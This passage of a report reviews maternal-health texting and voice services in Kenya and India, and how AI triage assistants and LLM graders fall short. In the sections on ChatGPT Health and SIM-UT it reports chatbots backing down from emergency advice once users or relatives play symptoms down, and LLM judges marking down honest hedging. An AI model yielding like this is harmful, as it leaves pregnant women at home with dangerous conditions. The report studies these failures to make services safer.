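
Mobile WACh NEO, another Kenyan trial, gave women much more contact with nurses and counted newborn deaths. *Associations between text communication engagement and maternal-neonatal outcomes* (Peng, Wetzler and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and how women used the service. Between September 2020 and February 2023, researchers at six facilities randomly assigned each woman to the texting service or to usual care without messages. Automated texts ran from 28 to 36 weeks of pregnancy until six weeks after the birth and were most frequent around the due date. They gave advice on newborn care and asked about danger signs in the baby. Women could reply free of charge at any time, and 12 trained nurses answered during business hours.

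Of the 2,470 women Peng and colleagues analysed, 92.6% sent at least one message. The typical woman sent 24 and received 14 replies from a nurse. Messages peaked at an average of 4.5 in the week of the birth.

The interactive texting service increased care-seeking but did not reduce newborn deaths, according to *Mobile WACh NEO trial results on the impact of interactive text communication* (2025), an announcement from the Global WACh research group at the University of Washington. Among women in the texting group whose babies' outcomes were known, 1.8% lost a baby in the first 28 days.

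This is a reason to doubt that better triage will save lives. Mobile WACh NEO had one nurse for about 200 women over the whole trial, whereas PROMPTS has one for nearly 40,000 users a year. An AI service is unlikely to offer more human attention than Mobile WACh NEO did. But business hours cover only about a quarter of the week, and PROMPTS staffs its urgent queue at night.

The trial was also too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. *Effectiveness of SMS-based interventions in enhancing antenatal care in developing countries*, a review, reports that the trial enrolled 5,020 women, or about 2,500 in each group. If 1.8% of babies die without the service, a trial of that size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deaths, which few people would expect from text messages, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a fall of one quarter.

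*Mobile Phone Intervention Reduces Perinatal Mortality in Zanzibar* (Lund, Rasch and colleagues, 2014), an older trial, tested a mobile phone programme for pregnant women. According to the review, the odds of perinatal death (a stillbirth or a death in the first week) were half those in the comparison group. The confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 0.93, so the true reduction could be anywhere from slight to very large. The programme also increased antenatal attendance and, in towns, births with skilled help. There was less room for such gains in the Kenyan trial, where 98% of the women gave birth in a facility.

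That figure may also explain how care-seeking could rise without deaths falling. Of the babies who died, 72% died in their first week, when survival probably depends heavily on the care given at birth. A text that sends a mother back to the same hospital on day five comes too late for a baby who needed help breathing on day one. Some of the extra visits may also have been for mild illnesses.

Women with secondary education sent an average of 0.35 messages a day, against 0.26 for those without it. More than 99% of the participants could read and write texts unaided, so reading difficulty explains little of this gap. The gap suggests that a service that waits for women to describe their problems will receive the fewest messages from those with the least schooling, who are often at higher risk. *Digital communication between mothers and community health workers to support neonatal health* describes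 a newer Kenyan trial in which community health workers answer the texts. The trial will compare newborn deaths using the records of 7,200 women.

### Voice calls in India

Two Indian programmes phone women with recorded messages, so the women don't need to read. The government runs one of them, Kilkari, which is the largest mobile health messaging programme in the world. A fictional "Dr Anita" speaks for about 75 seconds each week, from the second trimester until the child's first birthday. In *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 5,095 women in Madhya Pradesh to receive up to 72 of these calls or none. Only 56% of the women could read a sentence.

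The calls had no detectable effect on exclusive breastfeeding, the main outcome. Use of reversible contraceptives, such as condoms and pills, rose by 3.7 percentage points, and immunisation at ten weeks rose by 2.8 points. The gain in contraception was greatest among the poorest families. This is encouraging because programmes that rely on women writing in tend to favour the better educated. LeFevre and colleagues found no significant differences in the other maternal and child health outcomes.

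Kilkari has no triage, and a woman cannot report a symptom such as a headache to Dr Anita. *Another voice in the crowd*, a study of why such calls struggle to change behaviour, notes that most messages encourage listeners to contact their local health workers. In effect, every listener receives the same mild referral, whether or not she is ill.

The second programme, mMitra, sends recorded messages in Hindi and Marathi. It comes from ARMMAN, the nonprofit piloting the enrolment agent described earlier. Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge*, studied 2,016 pregnant women in poor areas of Mumbai. Women who received the messages had 1.72 times the odds of consulting a doctor about spotting or bleeding, 1.79 times the odds of saving money for the birth and 2.5 times the odds of giving birth in hospital.

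The result on bleeding is the most relevant in any of these trials because it concerns one specific danger sign, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers assigned every fourth woman to the comparison group rather than assigning women at random, and at the start the women assigned to receive messages were more likely to have a job and their own phone. Of the 22 practices compared, six differed significantly between the groups, and two of those six favoured the women who received no messages.

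Murthy and colleagues also checked women's answers against their clinic cards. More than 90% of the women said they had made at least three antenatal visits, but only 20% of the cards recorded that many. For the tetanus injection, the figures were 96% and 25%. Clinic staff may have left many cards incomplete. Even so, a gap this large is a reason to be cautious about any trial that relies on what women remember or choose to report, including the PROMPTS trial.

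### No trial compared ways of expressing doubt

All four trials compared a service with no service, so they cannot show which part of a service helped. None randomly assigned women to different wordings of the same advice, such as "this may be high blood pressure" and "go to a clinic today". The effect of admitting uncertainty on whether and how soon women seek care therefore cannot be determined from these trials.

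Most of the messages in these programmes expressed little uncertainty. The PROMPTS texts about danger signs list symptoms and tell a woman who has any of them to "go to the nearest hospital immediately". Kilkari and mMitra played fixed scripts. In Mobile WACh NEO, nurses wrote their own replies and presumably hedged some of them. But nurses hedge more when a case is unclear, so comparing hedged replies with plain ones would not separate the effect of the wording from that of the illness. The engagement pilot for MATRI compared two systems that differed in much more than wording, and it measured messages, not visits.

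### Why a woman may not go

Public health researchers divide the time before treatment into three delays: deciding to seek care, reaching a facility, and receiving care once there. PROMPTS mainly addresses the first. Delays in seeking care contribute to almost a third of maternal deaths in Kenya, according to NPR, and the Mulago Foundation reports that Jacaranda aims to cut deaths by 10%. If PROMPTS did this among its users only by speeding up their decisions, it would have to prevent about three in ten of the deaths that involve delays in seeking care. The foundation says Jacaranda needs to make a stronger case that it reduces mortality.

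Distance and lack of money can keep a woman from reaching care even after she has decided to go. Among the women in the PROMPTS trial, 31% had no access to a motor vehicle to get to hospital, and only 27% could easily find 2,000 Kenyan shillings (a little under $20) if someone in the household needed treatment. Alramamneh reports that in hilly Makueni County, where Kavindu lives, the rainy season can cut off some homes for a week or two. A woman in one of those homes could not follow a referral sent during that time.

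A visit also takes time away from work and children. About 23% of the women in the trial had worked for pay in the previous week, so they could lose wages. Many of the others had to find someone to look after their children, as Nyiva did for the two she had at home besides the newborn. Some women need a husband or mother-in-law to agree to the visit, as Hameed and colleagues found in Lahore. In the Kenyan programme that texted women with HIV every week, those who had told someone about their diagnosis were less likely to leave messages unanswered, and Nordberg and colleagues list the cost of attending the clinic among the problems that women reported. A woman who hides her condition from the person who pays her fare will find it hard to explain why she needs the money.

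The clinic may then be unable to help. Makueni has four gynaecologists, two of them at its main hospital. Studies that Vatsa and colleagues cite found that consultations in poorer countries often last less than five minutes, and that clinics in Kenya fully examined or counselled fewer than 60% of women. Christine Muteria, who heads the hospital's maternity department, told Alramamneh that some women fear the hospital, partly because they think a visit brings the pregnancy bad luck. PROMPTS also collects complaints of disrespectful treatment by staff, which could discourage women from going back.

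Jacaranda has not expanded into Kenya's semi-arid north, partly because the region lacks a comparable network of facilities to refer women to. In Garissa County, 31% of women make four antenatal visits, compared with 66% nationally. Referrals are therefore least useful in the places where a phone line would seem most valuable. Smisha Agarwal of Johns Hopkins University similarly told NPR that such services work best where the health system already functions.

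The losses from these obstacles compound. In an invented example, 100 women text about a real emergency. The software flags 90% of them, a nurse reaches 85% of those flagged, 70% of the women she reaches travel to a facility, and the facility treats 80% of those who arrive. Of the 100 women, 43 are treated. If the software flagged 99%, 47 would be treated. If it still flagged 90% but 85% of the women reached travelled, 52 would be treated. An operator that already has good triage may get more women treated by funding transport than by improving its model.

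PROMPTS messages advise women to prepare before anything goes wrong by saving money for transport, choosing a hospital and finding somebody who can support them. In its trial, women offered the service made slightly more preparations for the birth, and the mMitra women were more likely to have saved money. A nurse who phones about a danger sign can also ask how the woman will reach care, a question automated texts rarely include.

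### What a needless referral costs

Besides wasting the fare and the day, an unnecessary referral can make a woman trust the next warning less. When Chizi's baby stopped moving, she hesitated because exhaustion early in the pregnancy had frightened her once, and she thought this might be another false alarm. That earlier scare came from her own worry, not an alert from the service, and a false alarm from the service might undermine its advice more directly.

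This effect belongs in the cut-off for referral. Let d be the fall in the chance that she follows the next referral, and q the chance that she later has a real emergency. The full harm of a needless trip is then

C_false + d × q × C_miss

Suppose that missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as a wasted trip. If nothing else matters, the cut-off for going is then a 4.8% chance of an emergency. If q is 15% and each wasted trip lowers her willingness to go by 10 percentage points, the harm of a wasted trip rises from 1 to 1.3 and the cut-off rises to 6.1%. If each wasted trip lowers her willingness by 40 points, the cut-off rises to 9.9%. Even that larger drop only roughly doubles the cut-off, so a woman with a 10% chance of dangerously high blood pressure should still go.

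None of these trials measured d, which probably depends on what happens at the clinic. If the nurse tells a woman "your blood pressure is normal, and you were right to come", she may be at least as willing to go next time. If she queues all day and the nurse is annoyed at the interruption, she may ignore the next text and tell her neighbours to ignore theirs.

Needless referrals also take up clinic time. If the PROMPTS nurses sent half of the 1,050 flagged women to a facility, that would be about 22 visits a day in each county, at clinics that already have long queues and too few nurses. A busy clinic might absorb that number, but a service with many more false alarms, like TRACE in its test, would leave less time for seriously ill women.

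Women make fewer unnecessary trips if a nurse phones them after the software flags them and before they travel. Phoning 100 flagged women at four minutes each takes less than seven hours of a nurse's time. If the nurse tells 60 of them that they can safely stay at home, and is right about all 60, they save 240 hours of round-trip travel, assuming each lives two hours from the hospital as Nyiva did.

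## How does false reassurance arise, and what reduces it?

A woman who makes a needless trip can complain, but one who stays at home because of a falsely reassuring reply may never learn that it was wrong, and few people search a patient's old chats after a catastrophe. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, suspect that dangerous replies are underreported for this reason. They had doctors judge 888 answers that four chatbots gave in late 2024 to 222 questions of the kind people type into a search engine. Between 5% and 13.5% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. On nine questions, the doctors found fault with all four chatbots. Some of the nine could come up on any maternal health line, such as whether a woman with HIV can breastfeed, how to get rid of swollen ankles, and what to do about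 bleeding in pregnancy.

Newer models are probably safer, but these answers still show how false reassurance arises. It can start when the user leaves out a symptom, the reply opens with a harmless cause, a relative plays the problem down, or the reply comes late or not at all.

### The question nobody asked

The strongest evidence on omitted symptoms comes from human call handlers. In the Netherlands, people who fall ill in the evening phone an out-of-hours centre, where a call handler decides how soon they need care. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008), trained callers pretending to be patients or parents phoned 17 of these centres 357 times. Six of the seven cases formed three pairs. The two cases in each pair differed in a single fact, which the caller gave only if asked. In one pair, a parent says that a five-year-old has vomited and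 asks whether to give paracetamol. In one version the child is otherwise well, and home care is right. In the other he fell that afternoon and has a swelling on his head, and a doctor should see him the same evening.

| Problem | Fact that the caller gave only if asked | Right advice when there was no such fact | Right advice when there was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vomiting child | Head injury a few hours earlier | 96% | 2% |
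| Nosebleed | New bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Fever | Missed doses of malaria tablets | 94% | 22% |

On average, the call handlers asked 21% of the questions that a panel of GPs considered essential. They almost always advised home care, which was correct when nothing serious was wrong. If the researchers had used only the simple versions of the cases, the centres would have looked nearly perfect. An assistant that told everyone to rest would also do well on such a test. These cases were moderately urgent, though, and Derkx and colleagues note that triage staff respond much more accurately to very urgent ones.

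Users leave out facts partly because they don't always know which ones matter (*What's Up, Doc?*, 2025). In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, the simulated patients must not treat a fact missing from the record as absent or normal. The same rule would suit an assistant.

Models often give advice before they have asked enough questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patients' stories in stages and checked whether each reply suited what the patient had revealed so far. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so in 19.0% of cases. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The models' most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment instead of asking. Hua and colleagues also point out that a reassuring reply can stop the user from saying more, so nobody learns about the symptom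 they left out.

### A harmless cause in the first line

Some of the answers that Draelos and colleagues collected may have been true in every sentence but misleading as a whole. They offered a harmless explanation, and a patient who thinks it fits has no reason to look further. Gemini's answer about swollen neck glands listed common causes such as ear infections, and Llama's answer about a sudden change in bowel habits listed diet, stress, travel and infection. Neither mentioned cancer. GPT-4o's answer about treating sciatica in pregnancy took the diagnosis as correct, although back pain can be a sign of early labour.

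The harmless cause is also the more likely one. In the invented group of 960 women who text about a headache and swollen feet without mentioning their sight, "this is common in pregnancy" would be a fair explanation for 93%. The other 66 would stay at home with dangerously high blood pressure if they were told this. A model that aims for the most likely explanation will give this answer, and it would score well on a diagnostic test.

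Adding a warning further down an answer may not help. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), doctors read ten answers in which GPT-5 corrected a user's false assumption. In three of them, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. Someone who asks how to judge the results of a dangerous diet may get a warning followed by the list they wanted of what to monitor. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who tells ChatGPT only that they feel dizzy. The answer began with advice to sit down and sip water, went on to a long list of emergency signs, and ended with the questions it should have asked first.

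A single text message is too short for a warning like this to get lost among other details. It is also too short to describe both a harmless cause and a dangerous one and explain how to tell them apart, so the operator has to choose which cause to include.

### Relatives who play it down

A husband or mother-in-law may tell a woman that her headache is nothing, and she may repeat this to the assistant. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such remarks change an AI system's advice in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the general public. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it, according to OpenAI figures cited in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a news release from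 Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution.

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added test results and examination findings. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble reaching care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had already decided the right answers from clinical guidelines. For half of the versions, they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

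ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies (33 of 64 responses), telling the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses. It made this error in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In a further test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a torn aorta, it chose the emergency department all 128 times. It also sent people to a doctor in 65% of the cases that needed only home care.

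In its asthma explanations, ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs but treated the absence of a worse one as reassuring, for example because the patient had not yet lost the ability to speak in full sentences. The Dutch call handlers made a different error, assuming there was no head injury when none was reported. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence would not have exposed its error, because among responses to the same vignette it did not predict which were right.

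The remarks from friends and family affected the advice only in the vignettes with two acceptable answers. There, the advice moved away from its usual level in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This is larger than the raw odds ratio of about 4.5 because their statistical model compares responses to the same vignette.

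Even that overstates the danger, because only 21 of the 40 shifts in these vignettes were towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 responses were less urgent than any answer the doctors accepted. In the vignettes with a single right answer, the remarks made no significant difference.

However, a single remark in a one-off question puts only mild pressure on a chatbot. In the longer conversations of *SIM-UT* (2026), chatbots recognised bleeding in pregnancy as an emergency, then dropped the warning when simulated users played the bleeding down. An operator could prevent this with ordinary software that lets only a nurse cancel an escalation. This would cause some needless calls, but a woman who says the bleeding has nearly stopped may be repeating what someone next to her has just said.

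### Would another test have given another result?

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a news site for British doctors. The study's prompts required ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. To examine how much this matters, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer. The table covers the four emergency vignettes behind the 52%.

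| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation and a confidence score | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

The models' free-text answers to these four cases looked three times as dangerous as their answers to the original prompt, but every free-text "miss" advised the patient to get care the same day. The two LLMs that scored the answers had classed this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who checked two of these answers considered them safe.

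In an earlier experiment with differently written cases, the format had the opposite effect. When the case was an asthma attack, three models chose the letter for emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs, but all three recommended emergency care every time they answered in their own words.

This is good evidence against treating 52% as the rate at which AI systems miss emergencies. It does not show that ChatGPT Health does better, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. It also does not show that the models gave the same advice in every format and only the scoring changed, because they wrote a new answer for each format. The models did badly in every format on the asthma case without test results, but the doctor who audited the scoring did not agree that this case had to be an emergency. Part of the dispute is therefore about medicine, and even a perfect test would not settle it.

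### When the next message never comes

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that in 60% of 720 free-text answers, the models made escalation depend on something the patient had to check or report, for example "go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250". At least one direct question appeared in 37%. They defend such answers as a sensible first turn in a conversation, and they are probably right about a chat window, where the patient can check, report back and get firmer advice.

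A patient advised by SMS may not report back. The Kenyan women with HIV who received a weekly greeting left half of the messages unanswered, and a woman using a borrowed phone may have returned it before a question arrives. Patients may also be unable to check a condition in the advice. For example, someone without a blood pressure cuff can't use "if your blood pressure is above 140/90".

Conditional advice is safe only if it also tells patients what to do when they can't check the condition. In one of the diabetes cases, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones, get care the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if checking was impossible. That last condition covers patients who have no meter, but an LLM would probably cut it when shortening the reply to 160 characters.

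Suppose 100 women with dangerously high blood pressure receive this text: "If your sight is blurred, go to hospital. If not, tell us how bad the headache is." Forty have blurred sight and go. Of the other 60, half reply, and the assistant sends them to a clinic. The remaining 30 have not been told to go anywhere, and they could take the text to mean that clear sight is a good sign. Ending the text with "have your blood pressure checked today in any case" would give all 30 something safe to do.

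Conditional advice can work by SMS if the user can check the condition immediately and without help, and if the message also includes instructions for people who don't meet it or don't reply.

### No reply as an answer

A woman who texts about a headache at night and hears nothing by morning may conclude that nobody thought it was serious. The evidence for this is indirect. *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) cites research on late cancer diagnoses in which patients had felt dismissed when a doctor did not explain what else might cause the symptom or what to do if it persisted. An unanswered text could plausibly have the same effect.

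Replies on these services are often late or missing. A fifth of the Nigerian chatbot's messages failed, and the nurse-midwives behind ASHABot took an average of 59 hours to agree on an answer. An automatic acknowledgement such as "We have received your message and will reply soon" makes matters worse if it persuades a sick woman to wait.

A holding message can instead include what to do if the nurse doesn't call: "A nurse will call you within 1 hour. If nobody calls, go to a clinic. If you bleed, have a fit or cannot see well, go to hospital now. Do not wait for us." This takes 154 characters. The list of signs is short, and a woman with none of them may be reassured by that, so the most important sentence is the second, which sends her to a clinic if an hour passes without a call. The operator should promise a call within an hour only if its nurses can manage that at the busiest time of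 day.

### Safety-netting

When doctors send a patient home without a certain diagnosis, they can limit false reassurance by safety-netting, which means telling the patient what to watch for, for how long, and what to do if it happens. Roger Neighbour, who introduced the term in 1987, based it on three questions for doctors to ask themselves: what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will find out if they are wrong, and what they will do then.

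Safety-netting suits illnesses that get worse in ways a person can notice, such as a child's cough. It does not work for the woman's headache. If tiredness is the cause, the pain should fade within a day, but if high blood pressure is the cause, the pain may also fade while the pressure stays high. She has no reliable way to find out that the assistant was wrong, so no list of symptoms can replace the blood pressure check.

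The World Health Organization's guidelines for treating children under five in poorer countries, known as Integrated Management of Childhood Illness, include a fixed list of warning signs. The health worker tells the mother to return immediately if the child cannot drink or breastfeed, becomes sicker or develops a fever. For a cough or cold, the list also includes fast or difficult breathing, and for diarrhoea, it includes blood in the stool or poor drinking. The health worker then asks the mother questions to check that she has understood.

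The core of the list fits in a 90-character text: "Go back at once if your child cannot drink or breastfeed, gets sicker or develops a fever." But WHO wrote the list for mothers whose child a health worker has just examined. If an assistant sends it to a mother whose child has not been examined, she may think she can stay at home until one of the signs appears. An assistant can safely repeat the list after a clinic visit, but before one it needs to ask about the signs that would make a visit urgent.

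How well safety-netting works in practice is uncertain, partly because doctors often leave it incomplete. In *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026) analysed 96 recorded calls between British GPs and their patients. The GPs gave safety-netting advice in 60% of the calls. In 65% of instances of this advice they did not say how soon to act, and in about a third the advice was no more specific than "if it gets worse". *Safety-netting advice documentation in out-of-hours primary care* covers 1,886 patient records, of which only one in five included a time after which a patient with persistent symptoms should seek help again.

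Patients' memories were also unreliable. Only 69% of those who had received the advice remembered it, and 37% of those who had not received it said that they had. An operator that phones users and asks "did we tell you when to seek help?" will therefore get many false yes answers.

Patients resisted the advice in about a quarter of instances, for example by saying they would try to sort it out themselves. A GP on the phone can hear this and respond, but the sender of a text cannot. However, a woman who can read and has her own phone can keep a text, whereas only 4 of the 96 consultations included anything in writing.

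The best trials concern sick children in rich countries. *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) combined studies comparing different kinds of advice with usual care. When parents received advice on paper, the odds of a return visit fell by about a quarter and the odds of an antibiotic prescription by about a third. Parents learned more from spoken advice, videos and websites than from paper, which is mildly encouraging for voice services.

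None of this shows that safety-netting catches serious illness. The researchers rated the evidence on antibiotic prescribing as very uncertain, and their pooled outcomes did not include missed emergencies. A fall in return visits could mean that parents coped better at home, or that the advice reassured some who should have come back.

Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed 95 documents on how to word advice to patients and concluded that explaining uncertainty helps to avoid false reassurance and makes patients more confident about coming back. Parents reacted better to hearing the most likely causes than to a bare statement of uncertainty. Most of the research was qualitative, and only 2 of the 64 research articles were randomised trials.

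### One message, three replies

Suppose a woman texts "My head aches and my feet are swollen." The service's records show that she is 34 weeks pregnant. The service does not know her blood pressure, how bad the headache is or whether she can see clearly.

A falsely reassuring reply could read, "Swollen feet and headaches are common in late pregnancy. Drink more water, rest and raise your legs. Go to the clinic if you have any bleeding." Each sentence in this 143-character reply is defensible, but the harmless explanation comes first. Rest and water give her something to do at home, and if the headache eases that evening, as many do, she will think the treatment worked. The only warning sign it mentions is bleeding, which is the wrong one for high blood pressure, as in the advice Kavindu received.

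A vague, hedged reply could be: "This may be normal, but it could be something more serious. We cannot be sure. You may wish to see a health worker if you are worried or it gets worse." This is 151 characters long and admits the doubt, but it doesn't say what the serious possibility is or what would settle the question. It suggests a visit if she is worried, but some of the women in Lahore had learned to put up with pain and dizziness. It also suggests a visit if "it gets worse", but she cannot feel her blood pressure rise. A relative who doesn't want to pay the fare can quote "This may be normal".

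A better reply, at 158 characters, is: "Your headache can mean dangerous high blood pressure. Get it checked today, even if the pain stops. If pain is severe or your sight blurs, go to hospital now."

- "Your headache" leaves out the swollen feet, because they are the easier half of her message to explain away. In the South African and Pakistani interviews, headache was also far more common among women with pre-eclampsia than among those with normal blood pressure.
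- "Can mean" puts the doubt on the cause and leaves the instruction firm.
- "Get it checked today" applies whether or not she replies or gets worse. It names no clinic, so a pharmacy or a health worker with a cuff will do if one is nearer.
- "Even if the pain stops" answers the likeliest reason for staying at home, whether it comes from her or from somebody else in the house.
- "If pain is severe or your sight blurs" names things that she can judge alone and at once. "Pain" is broader than "headache" and also covers severe pain under the ribs, another symptom of pre-eclampsia.

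The reply does not mention that most headaches in pregnancy are harmless, and it contains no question. A separate text can follow: "Can you get to a clinic today? Reply 1 for yes, 2 for no." If she answers 2 or does not answer, a nurse should phone her. She can still follow the advice if this second text never arrives.

WHO's guide to pregnancy and newborn care for health workers says that a pregnant woman should go to a hospital or health centre immediately, day or night, if she has severe headaches with blurred vision. If her fingers, face or legs swell, she should go as soon as possible. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, is stricter. It says pregnant women should see a health professional immediately if they have a severe headache, problems with their sight, severe pain just below the ribs, vomiting, or sudden swelling of the face, hands or feet.

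Like NICE's advice, the better reply gives severe pain and blurred sight as separate reasons to go at once. It leaves out vomiting and sudden swelling for lack of space. NICE advises a woman with either of these to go immediately, whereas this text would send her the same day. This weakness is real but limited, because the text tells her to go today whether or not she has a listed sign. The falsely reassuring reply would leave her at home. Clinicians would have to decide whether a woman whose message arrives at nine in the evening should go to hospital that night or to a clinic in the morning, and change "today" to match.

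A voice service has more room and can say:

"This is about your headache. It can mean that your blood pressure is dangerously high. The only way to know is to have it measured. Please go today, even if the pain stops. If the pain is severe, or if you cannot see clearly, go to hospital now. I will say that again. Have your blood pressure measured today. If the pain is severe, or if you cannot see clearly, go to hospital now. If you cannot go today, press 1 and a nurse will call you."

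These 87 words take about 40 seconds to say slowly. A caller who hangs up after 15 seconds has already heard the danger and the instruction. The extra length allows for repetition and one more statement of uncertainty, which points her to the blood pressure check. "If you cannot see clearly" replaces "your sight blurs" because it is closer to how people talk. Each condition comes before its instruction. The offer of a nurse comes last because only the women who cannot go today need it.

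## How can an operator find out whether its messages are safe and understood?

A clinician can easily see which of those three replies to the headache is best, but nobody can review thousands of replies a day that carefully. Many operators therefore have a second LLM grade the first one's replies, but it can score a worse reply above a better one.

### When an LLM grades the replies

MATRI's developers used Gemini Pro to grade GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 781 real questions. According to *MATRI*, early versions of this judge agreed with maternal health experts only 68.3% of the time. The judge marked down answers that admitted ignorance, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and marked advice from Indian guidelines as wrong.

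At first the judge relied on its own medical knowledge. The developers then gave it the guideline passages that MATRI had retrieved for each question and asked whether the passages supported each claim. Agreement improved substantially, though they do not give a new percentage. The judge can still miss a falsely reassuring answer if MATRI retrieves the wrong passage, such as one about ordinary swelling for a woman with pre-eclampsia, because that passage will support the answer.

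Other LLM judges have also penalised hedged answers. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers added hedges to answers that people had already checked for correctness. A small Llama model accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 47.8% when they were hedged. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged (87.2%, up from 46.8%), so hedging made it reject more answers whether or not they were correct. A larger Llama model accepted 94.8% of the plain correct answers and 91.8% of the hedged ones. Human judges showed no such bias.

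Those judges are old, and current ones may be much less biased. An operator can easily check by adding "we cannot be sure of the cause" to 100 replies that clinicians have approved and seeing whether the scores fall. If they do, an operator that keeps whichever prompt scores highest will gradually remove honest doubt from its messages.

The experts did not agree closely with each other either. Three of them rated 59 of MATRI's answers, and the researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

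| Criterion | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Communication quality | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| Suitability for local language and culture | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Kappa shows whether the raters pick out the same answers as bad, and on communication they hardly did. The judge's communication score was within half a point of the experts' average 74% of the time, on a scale from 1 to 3. But if most answers deserve a good score, a judge that gave every answer a good score would also do well on this simpler measure.

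The judge's 0.045 is partly due to the judge and the experts rating different things. The experts rated whether a reader of average literacy could follow the answer and whether it was concise, while the judge's figure averaged its scores for completeness and tone. But the experts all used the same definition and still reached only 0.14. Specialists seem to be poor at predicting what women with little schooling will understand, so an operator has to ask them directly.

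### Simulated users who play down their symptoms

Grading single replies also doesn't show what happens when the user argues. *SIM-UT*, published in October, describes tests of three WhatsApp assistants: one for hearing problems in South Africa, one that coaches Kenyan women with diabetes, and one that screens people in India for a breathing programme. An LLM played the user and wrote to each assistant's real WhatsApp number for up to ten turns. Another LLM then graded each whole conversation.

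Each simulated user combined a persona with a scenario. The persona specified how the person writes, what she believes and what she can afford. One was a Kenyan woman who mixes Swahili and English and is tired of being told to eat brown rice when she can afford only maize and wheat flour. The scenario specified her problem that day, such as a baby that has moved less than usual, which she mentions during a chat about diet. Local staff based the personas on past conversations and corrected them until they seemed realistic. The researchers had to write resistance into the scenarios because simulated users are unrealistically cooperative by default.

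The assistants usually recognised an emergency at first but backed down when the user played down the symptoms. When a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less and added that babies sleep a lot, the assistant replied that a few small movements "can be normal". In the first Kenyan tests, the assistant kept to its advice in only 2 of the 9 scenarios of this kind. After several rounds of changes, it did so in all 9. In one conversation about bleeding at 18 weeks of pregnancy, it kept to its advice even though the user said that the bleeding was tiny and had stopped, she had no pain, she might waste the hospital's time, her partner was at work and the internet called it common.

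Some of the failures came from the software around the model. One assistant raised a concern with a woman about high blood pressure after birth, and the conversation closed when she politely acknowledged it. Another handed a woman over for clinical review and returned her to the main menu, so neither the model nor a person received her next message, which was about voices telling her to harm her baby. Changing the prompt would not have fixed either fault.

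The scores improved greatly, but they are hard to interpret. In South Africa, the share of the ChatGPT version's conversations that met the standard for communication quality rose from 42% to 97%. An LLM graded them on a criterion that MATRI's experts could not agree on. The researchers also added scenarios between rounds, and a fault in the Kenyan set-up carried one user's memory over to the next, so the assistant addressed a farmer as a new mother. An operator should keep some scenarios for a final test, because improvement on scenarios that guided the repairs is little evidence of how the assistant will handle new ones.

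One failure remained after the repairs. The South African assistant refused seven times to tell a parent that a child with signs of meningitis could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

*SIM-UT* points out that users' ratings would not expose these problems, because a woman who has just got the assistant to drop its warning will find the reply helpful. Human testers can find them, and Derkx and colleagues used trained callers in the same way years before LLMs. A nurse with a basic phone could send a few invented cases each month in the local language, which would also test the network and the speech recognition.

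### Reading the messages that nobody reread

An operator cannot use invented cases to measure how many real emergencies its service misses. Most operators learn about mistakes from nurses, who are more likely to see false alarms than missed emergencies. A nurse who phones a woman whose message was flagged soon finds out if the alarm was false, but when the software treats a message as routine and answers it, no nurse may ever see it.

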